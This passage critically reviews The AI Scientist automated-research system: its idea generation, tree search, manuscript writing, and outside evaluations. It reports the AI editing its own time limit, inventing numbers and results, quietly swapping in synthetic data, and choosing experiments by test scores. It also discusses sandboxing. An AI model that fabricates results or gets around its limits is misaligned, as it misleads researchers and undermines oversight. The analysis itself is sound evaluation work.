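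The team supplied two seed ideas, and the system added ten. It judged all twelve to be novel, including well-known techniques such as micro-batching. The team had chosen both seed ideas knowing that they were not new. One was to adapt the learning rate during training. The other was e-fold cross-validation, a recent proposal that already had papers under that exact name on Semantic Scholar. In the same team's earlier trials, however, the system had occasionally rejected an idea.

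Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system could not fix its own code, and it often cycled through the same faulty versions. Both seed ideas ran, so the system failed on half of the ten ideas it had proposed itself.

Beel and colleagues also measured how much the code changed. The template had 6,260 characters. In the seven successful experiments, the first round of editing added an average of 529 characters, or about 8%, and the next four rounds added 118, 83, 66 and 21. They take these small additions as a sign of limited adaptability. Character counts are a crude measure, though, because changing a setting from 0.1 to 0.5 adds no characters and may be the change an experiment needs. The errors in the experiments are stronger evidence.

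The e-fold experiment is the clearest case. In k-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the data into k parts, trains the model k times with a different part held out each time, and averages the results. E-fold cross-validation is meant to save energy by using a smaller number of parts that still gives a reliable estimate. The system planned to compare 2, 3, 4 and 5 parts, but its code used 2 every time. It also presented e-fold as better than k-fold cross-validation without ever running k-fold for comparison. Beel and colleagues point out that e-fold can save energy but, by design, cannot improve on the results of the full procedure.

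The system's standard instructions may have contributed to this mistake. They tell the model that the baseline results are already available and that it does not need to rerun the baseline. This makes sense for a change to the training method, but the template's baseline used a single fixed split of the data, so the comparison this idea required did not exist.

All seven successful experiments led to manuscripts, six to eight pages long. These are the main faults that the team counted:

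| What the team checked | Result |
|---|---|
| References per paper | Median of 5, ranging from 2 to 9 |
| References from 2020 or later | 5 of 34 |
| Papers with structural faults, such as missing figures or repeated sections | 4 of 7 |
| Papers with wrong or invented numbers | 4 of 7 |

One manuscript still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". None of the results had confidence intervals, which would show how much the numbers might vary by chance. In one paper, the system claimed its algorithm was more energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds. It did not address whether a one-second difference was meaningful or discuss the increase in memory use. The wrong numbers are a more serious problem than the invented chip in the dual-scale paper, because they include performance results and experimental settings.

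The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers. It rightly criticized the use of a single small dataset, which was the team's choice, but it overlooked the most serious errors.

Beel and colleagues were nevertheless impressed. They found the system easier to install than some online reports had suggested, and it produced complete manuscripts with little human help. Excluding installation, the project took 25 hours of human work, about three and a half hours per paper, and language model fees were only a few dollars per paper. They estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours for a comparable paper and an experienced researcher 10 to 20. They compare the papers to the work of an "unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline", and they think an instructor who didn't check the code might give such a paper a passing grade.

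The comparison of working times is rough. The team estimated how long people would take instead of measuring it. The 25 hours it gives for the system include some time for reviewing outputs and refining results, but four of the seven papers still had wrong or invented numbers, and fixing such a paper may take longer than writing it.

The test was also small, covering one topic, one dataset and one template, and Beel and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not generalize. They used GPT-4o, while Claude had done better in the developers' runs. GPT-4o produced seven papers from twelve ideas, a higher rate than its 28% in those runs, but twelve ideas are too few for a meaningful comparison. The failures closely match those that Lu and colleagues had reported from their own templates, so the Siegen team's template is unlikely to have been the main cause.

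### Old ideas and an early one

A system that searches the literature poorly can repeat published work without any sign that it has done so. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that The AI Scientist can write a whole paper on an idea without discovering that somebody has already explored it. People make this mistake too, but they usually present their work along the way to colleagues who may recognize the idea, and The AI Scientist does not. Yamada and colleagues suggest adding literature checks throughout the process or asking people for comments.

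The system also repeats itself. Four of the ten highlighted papers came from the diffusion template, and two of those use two-branch networks, which suggests that the models kept returning to the same few designs. The second of these, "DualDiff", does differ from the dual-scale paper in an important way, because it adds a loss term that encourages the two networks to specialize. Lu and colleagues praised it as a radically different approach to a similar idea.

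As a counterexample, Yamada and colleagues cite an idea generated by The AI Scientist that a human team, DeMoss and colleagues, later pursued and published in the peer-reviewed journal *Physica D* in 2025. Yamada and colleagues do not say which generated paper contained the idea. The most likely candidate is "Grokking Through Compression", one of the ten highlights, which connects grokking with the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description of the explanation and the data together.

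The connection is easy to see in modular arithmetic. A network that has memorized a thousand sums has to store a thousand separate answers, while a network that has learned the rule needs to store only the rule. If grokking is the change from memorizing to using a rule, the network should become simpler when it happens. The AI Scientist measured simplicity by counting the parameters larger than a small threshold ε:

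complexity = number of parameters θᵢ with |θᵢ| > ε

This number changed along with grokking, but it is a very crude measure because it depends on the choice of ε and treats all parameters above the threshold as equally complex. Lu and colleagues found the idea particularly interesting but the execution poor. The generated paper did not try other measures of description length or include basic ablations. It also lacked a related work section and contained a figure the model had made up.

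Yamada and colleagues say that the human team carried out the idea more effectively, and they call the example anecdotal. It shows that the system could propose something that specialists later considered worth publishing, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. The twelve runs produced more than 600 ideas on three narrow topics, so anyone looking back has a good chance of finding at least one that resembles a later paper. The system also had no way of recognizing which idea it was. In Claude's list of grokking ideas, the proposal on description length got a 9 for interestingness, as did nearly all the others.

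### Unexpected code and how to contain it

The 2024 software placed few restrictions on the code the models wrote, which led to the runaway processes, the terabyte of saved checkpoints and the attempts to extend the time limit. The models also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries, which is a security risk because a library is someone else's code and runs with the same permissions as the experiment.

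Lu and colleagues recommend a container and limits on storage and internet access, which are forms of sandboxing, or running code in an isolated environment. Yamada and colleagues add a limit on processes. These measures closely match the incidents, since a process limit stops a script that keeps launching copies of itself and a storage cap stops a script from filling the disk. A time limit is reliable only if it is enforced from outside the container, where the model's code cannot change it.

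Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, who both worked on The AI Scientist, co-wrote *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of AI systems that reached a goal in ways their designers had not expected. It distinguishes systems that exploit a badly chosen measure of success from those that exploit a weakness in their surroundings. Both kinds of exploit occurred in the 2024 runs. The language models that could see later characters got good scores without doing the task, and the edits to the time limit changed the conditions of the experiment.

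A sandbox helps only with the second kind, because it protects the computer but doesn't make the results correct. A program can stay within every limit and still leak the answers to the network it is training. For scientific work, Dharna and colleagues recommend catching such errors through independent replication, experimental validation and expert scrutiny. The template-based version did none of these before it wrote a paper.

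## The 2025 version: writing code from scratch and searching a tree of experiments

The template-based version could study a topic only if someone had already written a template for it, but the template-free version needs just a description of the topic. A model proposes an idea, writes the first experiment itself, and then produces dozens of variants, keeping the most promising.

Besides code, a template supplied a dataset, a measure of success, a plotting script and a baseline that people had run and checked. In the template-free version, a model chooses the measures of success directly after finishing the idea. It also chooses the datasets and writes a new plotting script for each experiment. The system has to build its own baseline, which takes up the first two of its four experimental stages. It no longer uses the Aider coding assistant, because Aider was designed to edit existing programs.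 The model now writes a complete program every time.

A program written from scratch often fails on the first attempt, and a model that picks its own baseline may pick a poor one. The system searches through many attempts to make up for both problems.

### Proposing an idea before any code exists

The 2024 prompt addressed the model as a PhD student and included the training script. The 2025 prompt addresses it as an experienced researcher whose ideas should resemble exciting grant proposals, each starting from a simple question, observation or hypothesis. This prompt contains the topic description and the model's earlier proposals, but no code.

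In each round, the model writes its reasoning and then either searches Semantic Scholar or finalizes the idea. The software returns any search results in the next round, and the model can use them to revise the proposal. The model has to search at least once before it finalizes. The finished proposal contains a name, a title, a short hypothesis, a comparison with related work, an abstract, a list of experiments, and a section on risks and limitations. It no longer includes ratings for interestingness, feasibility and novelty, but those had varied too little to be very useful.

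The more important change is when the model searches the literature. The template-based version completed an idea first and then searched for a reason to discard it. The 2025 version searches while developing the idea, so if the model finds its method in an existing paper, it can change the question or the method and keep the rest. Yamada and colleagues also hope that starting from an abstract leads to more fundamental ideas than starting from existing code. But the search still uses the same database, the model only has to run one query, and it still judges the novelty of its own work.

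Without existing code to work from, the system can also more easily propose ideas it cannot build, which was already a common problem in 2024. The new instructions limit proposals to what an academic lab could afford. They also ask for ideas that can start from "the provided codebase", which no longer exists. The phrase is probably left over from the older version.

### Finding data

The system gets its data mainly from the Hugging Face Hub, a website where researchers share datasets and models. A program can download many of the Hub's datasets with one line of code, already split into training and evaluation sets.

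The prompt lists ten example datasets with the code for loading each one. They include handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10), satellite images, medical images, film reviews and algebra problems. The model can use others, and people can edit the list. If a dataset is not on the Hub, a person has to download it and add instructions for loading it. Yamada and colleagues call the approach "somewhat ad-hoc", because the one-line method doesn't work for every dataset.

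Synthetic data is another source. The instructions for the first experiment tell the model to create it "if needed" and let the model decide when that is.

### The life of a node

Each attempt at an experiment is a node in the search tree. It starts with a request to the code model, which is Claude Sonnet 4 by default. The model replies with a plan of seven to ten sentences and a complete single-file Python program. For the first experiment, it should write a simple working baseline and leave improvements for later.

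The software runs the program immediately, with a one-hour limit. If the program crashes, the software stores the error message, marks the node as buggy and stops work on that node. Any repair to the code becomes a new node.

A program that finishes leaves a file of measurements. The instructions require it to report its loss on the validation set at regular intervals and to save every metric, so that later steps can draw figures without repeating the training. Researchers usually divide their data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of a method, and a test set that they should use only once, for the final measurement.

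Next, a model reads the saved numbers and the code and writes a script that draws the figures. GPT-4o, used here as a vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text), then checks the figures for problems such as missing legends, unclear labels and misleading plots. If it finds one, the software marks the node as buggy even though the experiment ran. Only a node that passes both steps counts as non-buggy.

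The label is therefore weak evidence that the science is sound. The code for the 2024 dual-scale denoising paper passed only two of four calculated numbers to part of the network, but it would still have run and produced tidy figures. In the later setup, OpenAI's o3 also reads the code after each run and adds a critique to the node. The critique might identify such an error, but it is not part of the published rule for marking a node buggy.

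Yamada and colleagues also describe tighter limits on what the programs can do. Each program runs in its own process and interacts with the operating system only by reading and writing files in that run's folder. It must also have some internet access, since it downloads datasets.

### Choosing what to try next

In the template-based version, each experiment built on the one before, so a bad third experiment became the starting point for the fourth. The template-free version keeps all its attempts and can return to any of them. Yamada and colleagues adapted this approach from AIDE, a 2025 system that tackles machine-learning engineering tasks by searching a tree of programs.

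1. The software selects several nodes to extend. With a fixed probability, it picks a buggy node.
2. Otherwise, GPT-4o compares the non-buggy nodes and picks the most promising one, considering the metrics, the course of training and the quality of the plots.
3. The code model writes a new program, or child, for each selected node. For a buggy parent, it receives the old code, the output and the comments on the figures, and tries to fix the problem. For a non-buggy parent, a model first identifies the biggest weakness and suggests a remedy, and the code model then writes an improved version.
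4. The software runs all the children at the same time. Each one goes through the cycle of execution, plotting and criticism.
5. The children join the tree, and the next round begins.

Step 2 is a best-first search, in which the system extends the node that currently looks best instead of the newest one. AIDE chooses that node using a single number, such as accuracy on the validation set. In research, one number rarely settles which version is better. A method might be more accurate on one dataset and less accurate on another, or reach a good score only after unstable training. A language model can take such differences into account, but it can also misread a plot or rely on the wrong number.

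The prompt for finding weaknesses also tells the model never to criticize a lack of statistical rigor, because the system handles that later. The search therefore often builds on single runs, some of which may have been lucky.

In *Nature*, Yamada and colleagues show a search tree with typical changes. The research idea was to slow learning in parts of a network so that it relies less on misleading shortcuts. The first program created a version of MNIST with a color bias. Later nodes fixed a crash, added a dataset of celebrity faces and another of birds on land and water backgrounds, balanced the combinations of digit and color so that none was empty, and switched to a network already trained on other images. Much of this is repair work rather than new science, as in most human projects.

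### Four stages

A component called the experiment progress manager divides the work into four stages, each with its own search tree.

The first stage is a preliminary investigation, which ends when the system has a basic program that runs. In the second, the system tunes hyperparameters to make the baseline stronger. It carries out the main research plan in the third stage and runs ablation studies in the fourth.

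The third and fourth stages end when they have used up their budgets. In the third stage, the manager also checks how long the experiments take. If they finish well before the time limit, the manager suggests more complex ones.

Yamada and colleagues give two different rules for when the second stage ends. In the Methods section of the *Nature* article, it ends when the training curves have converged and the code has run successfully on at least two datasets. In the supplement, it ends when the code outperforms the baseline on the metrics that the model chose earlier. A method that trains smoothly on two datasets but improves nothing would satisfy only the first rule. Under the second rule, a negative result could keep a project in the tuning stage until it ran out of nodes.

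At the end of each stage, a language model evaluates the leaf nodes (those without children) and selects the most promising one. That node becomes the root of the next tree, and the search drops the other branches. This saves a lot of computation, but it can permanently discard a promising approach whose first implementation was poor. Every later experiment also builds on the selected program, including any flaws in it.

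### Nodes with special jobs

Besides ordinary repairs and improvements, the system creates four special kinds of node.

Each hyperparameter node in the second stage tries a new configuration, and each ablation node in the fourth stage tries a new ablation. For both types, the software keeps a list of what it has already tested so the model doesn't waste runs on repeats. In the 2024 version, the archive of ideas had no safeguard against repeats except an instruction telling the model to make each idea different.

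According to Yamada and colleagues, the manager replicates the selected experiment at the end of each stage. Replication nodes run the same experiment as their parent with different random seeds. An aggregation node then collects the results and plots their mean and standard deviation, without running any new experiment.

Replication addresses one of the main weaknesses of the template-based version, whose limit of five experiments left little room for repeated runs. It doesn't completely solve the problem, because it happens after selection. If the system picks the luckiest of twelve nodes and then replicates it, the replications show that the score was partly luck, but the system has already discarded the other eleven.

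### Models and settings

Yamada and colleagues used small pilot runs to choose a model for each job. The table lists the models in the *Nature* version of the system.

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | OpenAI o3 |
| Planning and programming experiments | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Criticizing the code after a run | OpenAI o3 |
| Examining figures and choosing nodes to improve | GPT-4o |
| Summarizing the experiments | GPT-4o |
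| Writing the manuscript | A reasoning model such as OpenAI o1 |
| Reviewing the finished paper | OpenAI o4-mini |

The papers the team submitted to the ICLR workshop in 2025 came from an earlier setup, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code. The team changed several settings for the later experiments comparing different models.

| Setting | Workshop run | Later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Default code model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
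| Longest reply from that model | 8,192 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
| Probability of choosing a buggy node | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Maximum debugging depth | 3 | 4 |
| Running time per node | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Nodes in stage 1 | 21 | 16 or 20 |
| Nodes in stage 2 | 12 | 16 or 20 |
| Nodes in stage 3 | 12 | 16 |
| Nodes in stage 4 | 12 | 16 |

The debugging depth limits how many repairs in a row the system can attempt on one branch. With a debugging probability of 1.0, the workshop system improved a working program only when there were no buggy nodes it could still repair. A program that needed three repairs would use four of the 21 nodes in the first stage. At 0.2, only about one selection in five goes to a repair, which leaves more of the budget for improving working programs. The newer code model probably also made fewer mistakes.

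The workshop run allowed up to 57 nodes per paper, and the later experiments allowed 64 to 72. Running 57 nodes one after another, each for its full hour, would take more than two days, but running them in parallel kept the time per paper to between several hours and about 15 hours. The team later found that papers scored higher when the last two stages had more nodes.

### A journal that software can read

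The template-based version kept its journal as free text in a single file. In the template-free version, Yamada and colleagues made it a structured record that the software can export as JSON. For each node, the journal includes the plan, code, numerical results, error messages, running time, GPT-4o's comments on the figures, and the evaluations used to choose which node went on to the next stage.

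This lets readers trace a claim in the paper back to the program that produced it. However, the model that writes the paper receives a summary of the journal written by another model, so an error in the summary can reach the manuscript even if the saved numbers are right. One published run contains several such errors.

### One idea through all four stages

In the supplement, Yamada and colleagues include the summaries from an August 2025 run on "Attribute-Jacobian Regularization" (AJR). The idea concerns spurious correlations, patterns that help with the training data but have no connection to the answer. For instance, if most of the 3s in a training set are red, a network may learn to recognize red instead of the shape of a 3.

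AJR is meant to discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = ℓ + λ · ‖∂ℓ/∂α‖²

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, and α controls the suspected attribute, for example by blending a colored image with a gray one. The derivative ∂ℓ/∂α measures how much the loss changes when the color changes slightly. A network that depends on color has a large derivative and therefore a large penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The method doesn't need labels for which examples follow the misleading pattern.

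In the first stage, the system built a small test on colored MNIST digits. It divided the images into 20 groups by digit and color and measured accuracy in the worst group. This metric exposes a network's failure on a small group, such as green 3s, which an average can hide. Three nodes with AJR reached 69.6%, 94.9% and 95.6%. The summary calls the first of these a "significant improvement", but its key numbers include no result for ordinary training.

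The second stage varied the learning rate, batch size and length of training. It also added Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, with a color bias similar to the one in the digits. AJR raised worst-group accuracy on the digits from 94.4% to 95.4%, but on the clothing it fell slightly, from 31.5% to 31.1%. If the baseline in the supplement's stopping rule means ordinary training, AJR had beaten it on only one of the two datasets when the project moved to the next stage. The rule in the Methods section fits these results better.

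In the third stage, the system changed how it varied the colors, used a stronger network and added CIFAR-10 images with warm or cool tints. It compared ordinary training with three versions of AJR. Two adjusted the penalty's strength during training, one linearly and the other along a cosine curve. The third, the "multi-scale" version, measured sensitivity at several scales.

All four methods scored 100% on both the digits and the clothing, so those datasets could no longer show any difference between them. The clothing result is suspicious in itself, because even very good classifiers do not normally reach 100% on Fashion-MNIST. The altered images may have given away the answer. That left CIFAR-10:

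| Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.2% | 80.9% | 10.3 |
| AJR, linear | 91.7% | 81.5% | 10.2 |
| AJR, cosine | 90.1% | 79.8% | 10.3 |
| AJR, multi-scale | 86.7% | 71.1% | 15.6 |

The linear version is better than ordinary training by about half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The multi-scale version is clearly the worst of the four on every measure in the table. Yet the model that examined the figures wrote that CIFAR-10 highlights "the strengths of the Multi-Scale approach" in reducing spurious correlations. It also described the gap as smaller for this method, when it was about 50% larger than for the others.

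In the same record, some figures seem to be paired with the wrong descriptions. For example, the description of the loss curves is attached to a file whose name refers to worst-group accuracy. If the writing model relied on these comments instead of the numbers, it could recommend the method that performed worst.

The fourth stage ran ten ablations, and the supplement prints one of them. Yamada and colleagues introduce it as an experiment on the strength of the misleading attribute during training, but the printed record is for a different ablation, which compares four ways of setting λ. Its metrics contain only one result per dataset, so they don't show which way was best. That comparison appears only in the model's comments on the figures.

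An ablation should change only one part of a method, but this one seems to have changed much more than the way of setting λ. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.3%, compared with around 90% in the third stage, and the plan mentions a different penalty, based on the network's predictions instead of its loss. The result is therefore weak evidence about why the third-stage methods behaved as they did.

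The system explored the idea far more widely than the template-based version could have with five experiments. It did not find a convincing benefit, though the written comments repeatedly suggest one.

### A test for errors that a paper can hide

A finished paper would not show these contradictions, but readers can find them because the team published the records. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of Carnegie Mellon University designed experiments to expose such hidden errors in two open-source systems, the template-free AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory. Anthropic had deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet by then, so the researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini as The AI Scientist's code model and left the other models at their defaults.

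Luo and colleagues invented a task because the models might remember published results on a familiar dataset. Each example is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colors, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. Since the team controlled the rules and the data, it knew what an honest result should look like.

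**Easy datasets.** In the first experiment, the system had to pick four of 20 datasets that varied in difficulty. Their names were random letters, and their order changed each time. In one condition, the system also saw the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. It generated 1,000 ideas in each condition, but only about a third of them named specific datasets. The easiest fifth of the datasets made up 18% of the choices without the scores and 47% with them.

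This bias can make a method look better than it is. It can arise without any intent to deceive, since a model might treat a high previous score as a sign of a good dataset. Agent Laboratory had a different bias and chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its selections.

**Test data.** To find out whether the systems trained on the test set, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of its labels at random. Even a program that has learned the true rule perfectly will disagree with the flipped labels, so its expected accuracy can't exceed

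1 − (share of flipped labels)

or 80% and 70% here. A score well above the limit would suggest that the program had seen the test labels.

The AI Scientist exceeded the limit in five of 20 runs. One score was 80.3%, barely over the limit, one was 97.5%, and three were 100%. This happened because the system had used only part of the data or had created new data, without the flipped labels, and not for the reason the team had been looking for. The final paper sometimes did not mention the change in data.

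Luo and colleagues suspect that the system's internal feedback favors quick solutions with high scores. Its standard instructions may also contribute, since they permit synthetic data and warn the model to finish within the time limit. Whatever the cause, a reader who sees "100%" would assume it refers to the dataset named in the task.

**Metrics.** Another experiment gave the system two equally reasonable ways to measure accuracy. The first gives more weight to examples with more different shapes:

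SWA = Σ Cₛ(Sᵢ) · 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ] / Σ Cₛ(Sᵢ)

Here Cₛ(Sᵢ) is the number of different shapes in example i, and 1[yᵢ = ŷᵢ] is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The second metric, CWA, uses the number of different colors instead. The team could push one metric below the other by flipping labels on the examples with the most shapes or the most colors, then see whether the system reported only the higher score.

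The system did not cherry-pick between the two metrics. It reported both in 22 of 40 runs and only SWA in two, both times when SWA was the lower of the two. In the remaining 16 runs it used neither and substituted something else, such as training loss, so it often ignored an explicit part of the task.

**Selecting on the test set.** The last experiment, which produced the most serious result, tested how the tree search chooses between experiments. Luo and colleagues took 20 projects and collected five experiments from each, ranked so that the best one had the highest training, validation and test scores. They gave these to the part of the system that selects the most promising node. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and repeated the selection.

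| Rank by training and validation scores | Times chosen with the original test scores | Times chosen with the test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 164 | 63 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 (worst) | 0 | 98 |

Each column covers 200 selections. The system chose the worst experiment almost half the time once that experiment had the best test score. If it had ignored the test scores, the two columns would be about the same. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted the same way but less sharply, with the share of selections going to the worst experiment rising from 1% to 10%.

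Selecting on the test set inflates the reported result even when every number is accurate. Suppose twelve versions of a program are equally good, and their test scores differ only by chance. The system reports the highest score, although a new test set would probably give that version a lower one. A larger tree makes this worse, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

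The reversed scores are artificial, since a program rarely does worst in training and best on the test. The experiment shows what influences the choice, but not how much this inflates the results of a typical run. The substitute code model is unlikely to explain the outcome, because a different model makes the selection. Test results also reach the records of real runs. For example, the overall accuracy in the AJR ablation comes from a test set. Developers could fix this fairly simply by hiding test scores from the judge until the search ends.

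Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could detect such problems. For each of the four problems, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem, and inserted it by hand where it was rare. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the projects with the problem. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%, although it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Accuracy rose most for leaked test data, from 46% to 80%, because the code shows directly which data a program used.

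They recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code of any research done by an AI system. The journal that the template-free version keeps of its experiments already contains most of what an audit would need. The study covers only one artificial task and four kinds of error, so the rates could differ in ordinary use. Sakana AI does not appear to have published a reply, and the *Nature* article, accepted five months after the study came out, does not cite it.

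## The 2025 version: from experiment records to a finished manuscript

By the end of the ablation stage, the template-free version may have run more than 50 programs, each with its own data files, figures and comments. A workshop paper has room for about four pages and four figures. To condense the records to that length, one model summarizes the experiments, a script redraws the figures, and a reasoning model writes and then revises the paper.

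### Summarizing the experiments

GPT-4o condenses the experiment journal into three summaries, which cover the baseline, the main research and the ablations. They describe the experiments and include the main numbers, comments on the figures and the locations of the saved data files.

The summaries mix measurements with opinions. In the run on Attribute-Jacobian Regularization, for example, the entry for a validation accuracy of 90.6% includes a comment that this shows the method is effective. The writing model receives both, and the format doesn't mark the comment as less reliable than the number.

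The summaries that Yamada and colleagues print for the tuning and research stages describe only the best node. The writing model may therefore receive no information about how many other attempts the system made or how much worse they were.

### Redrawing the figures

A model then writes a single Python script that produces all the final figures. Each node drew its own figures during the experiments, so many overlap or differ in style. The script loads the saved data and combines related results, with up to three plots side by side. It handles errors in each plot separately, so one faulty plot does not stop the others. Plots of synthetic data go in the appendix.

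The script has to take its data from the saved files, although it may copy single numbers from the summaries. This should make the figures more dependable than the text, because most of the values in the figures come directly from the training runs. The model still decides which results to plot and how to label them.

### Writing the whole document at once

The 2025 version uses a reasoning model to write the paper, such as OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. The model receives the original idea, the three summaries, the figure script, descriptions of the figures and the current LaTeX file. It returns the complete paper in one reply, whereas the earlier version used Aider to fill in a template section by section. The references still come from a Semantic Scholar search.

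In their 2025 preprint, Yamada and colleagues present the change as a simplification. It also suits a short paper, because the section-by-section drafts were often repetitive and a model that writes the whole document can decide how to divide four pages among the sections. But the model also returns the whole file at every revision, so a correct sentence in one draft can change in the next.

The prompt for the workshop papers was written for "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on ideas that had not worked. It described negative and inconclusive findings as valid contributions. This removes one reason to exaggerate, since a paper could succeed there without a positive result.

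### Revising the draft

The writing model then revises the paper over several rounds, using information from other parts of the system.

| Possible problem | What the writing model receives | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty LaTeX | A list of warnings | A linter |
| Unused figures | Their file names | Conventional code |
| References to figures that do not exist | The names with no matching file | Conventional code |
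| Wrong length | The current and target page counts | The compiled PDF |
| Unclear figures or captions | A review of each figure | GPT-4o |
| Duplicate figures | A list of suspected duplicates | GPT-4o |
| Invented details | A reminder to look for them | None |

For the figure reviews, the software takes a screenshot of each figure and collects its caption and the passages that mention it, which it finds by searching for "Figure" and the number. It sends these to GPT-4o with the abstract. GPT-4o describes the image, then comments on whether the figure is clear, the caption matches it and the text explains it properly. It doesn't receive the saved data, so it has to read any values from the image.

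GPT-4o also reviews the selection of figures. The writing model can then merge sparse figures, move less important ones to the appendix or remove them. If the paper is too long, the instructions call for a more aggressive selection.

### What "do not hallucinate" can secure

The prompts repeatedly warn the model against inventing things. The figure script prompt includes "do NOT hallucinate data". The writing prompt has "Do not hallucinate new citations or any results not in the logs", and the revision prompt has "Do not hallucinate any details!"

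Such instructions make invention less likely, as they did with the ablation tables in the 2024 version, but they cannot rule it out.

To follow the instruction, the writing model needs a complete record of what happened, but it doesn't get one. It receives summaries instead of the logs mentioned in the prompt, along with the original idea, which lists planned experiments that the system may never have run. Other instructions encourage it to fill the gaps. The finished file must have no placeholders, and the appendix should include more details, such as hyperparameters. If the summaries omit the number of training steps, the model can meet both requirements by inserting a typical value.

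Conventional code can check a manuscript more reliably than the model can. The software already compares the figure names in the text with the files on disk, so it detects references to missing files even when the model doesn't. The published revision prompt doesn't include a similar list of citations missing from the bibliography or numbers missing from the saved results.

### One number, from training run to sentence

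One of the three manuscripts that the team later submitted to the workshop is about label noise, which means wrong labels in the training data. It studies the effect on calibration, or how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a classifier is 90% confident about each of 100 images but gets only 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps:

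ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The program sorts n predictions into 15 groups by confidence. For each group b, n_b is the number of predictions, acc(b) is the share that are correct, and conf(b) is the average confidence.

Yamada and colleagues compared the system's ECE function with one from a standard library, and the results matched apart from minor numerical differences, so the calculation was sound. A calculated value can still be lost if the program does not save it, because the later steps work from saved files. It can also be lost if the tree search selects a different node or if GPT-4o leaves it out of the summary.

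A value that survives reaches the paper by two routes. The figure script reads it from the data file, while the writing model relies mainly on the summary and the description of the figure. In this manuscript, the text has the ECE "reaching up to 0.35" at higher noise levels, but the figure shows 0.23 or 0.24. The incorrect 0.35 could have come from the summary, the description or the writing model itself. The figure review should have caught the mismatch, but the error was still in the paper when the team submitted it.

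The text also describes the trend incorrectly. It compares symmetric noise, which changes a label to any other class at random, with asymmetric noise, which changes labels from a given class to the same wrong class each time. The text says that asymmetric noise harms calibration more and makes the ECE rise faster. In the figure, however, the ECE for asymmetric noise rises at first but falls once more than 40% of the labels are wrong.

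Even a correct ECE would not establish the paper's main claim, that label noise makes classifiers overconfident. ECE measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy but not their direction, so an underconfident classifier can have the same score as an overconfident one. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, would show the direction. The system drew these diagrams during the experiments but left them out of the paper. According to the appendix, they were "not shown due to space constraints", although the page limit applied only to the main text.

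### Errors in the manuscripts

Yamada and colleagues list four typical faults in drafts they rejected: broken citations, missing figures, the wrong length, and the same figure in the main text and the appendix. Figures were missing because their file paths were incorrect. The broken citations had a similar cause. LaTeX identifies each reference by a short key, and if the key in the text has no match in the bibliography, the PDF shows a question mark instead of the citation.

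People checked the drafts for these faults before submission, but some remained. Two of the three submitted manuscripts have question marks in place of citations, including those for well-known datasets. The label-noise paper repeats several figures in its appendix. One repeated plot has a different vertical scale, which the team thinks may be why the duplicate check missed it.

A manuscript can also cite a real source that is the wrong one. The third manuscript tests whether a change in training helps a network handle new arithmetic expressions. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, but cites a 2016 textbook for it. A check for invented sources would not catch this error.

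The team compared the manuscripts with the code and found many incorrect details:

| Manuscript | What the text reports | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | 100 passes through the training data | 20 or 30 |
| Label noise | A learning rate that drops at two fixed points | A gradual cosine schedule |
| Pest detection | 25,126 images | About 2,500 |
| Pest detection | Weight decay of 0.0001 | 0.01 |
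| Arithmetic | A dropout rate of 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic | Penalty weights of 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.01 instead of these two |

Most of the incorrect values are plausible, and a reader could not detect them from the PDF. Another researcher who followed the paper would run a different experiment because of them. The error in the number of pest images probably arose because the team had cut the dataset to a tenth of its size to save time. The paper gives the original size.

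The label-noise paper also reports a result for an experiment that was never run. According to the paper, temperature scaling, which corrects a classifier's confidence by dividing its raw outputs by an adjustable number, slightly reduced the ECE. The team found that the code defines temperature scaling but never uses it. Yamada and colleagues think the writing model treated the method as tested because it appeared in the plans and code.

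A figure in the arithmetic paper shows that an LSTM with attention, a mechanism that lets a network focus on relevant parts of its input, reached 100% accuracy. The ordinary LSTM did much worse, at about 85% when the team repeated the experiment. Yet both the text and the caption describe the two models' performance as similar. Yamada and colleagues suspect that the conclusion in the text influenced the caption. When a caption agrees with the text, that is therefore weak evidence that either one is right.

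### Explanations that contradict an agent's own data

A paper can also report a result correctly but explain it wrongly. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) looked for this failure by comparing agents' explanations with the data they had produced. The study tested single coding agents, not The AI Scientist, with 20 runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and four each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

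The agents worked with a simulation of a light detector in ice. They had to find out whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One measure that works is the share of photons that arrive soon after the first:

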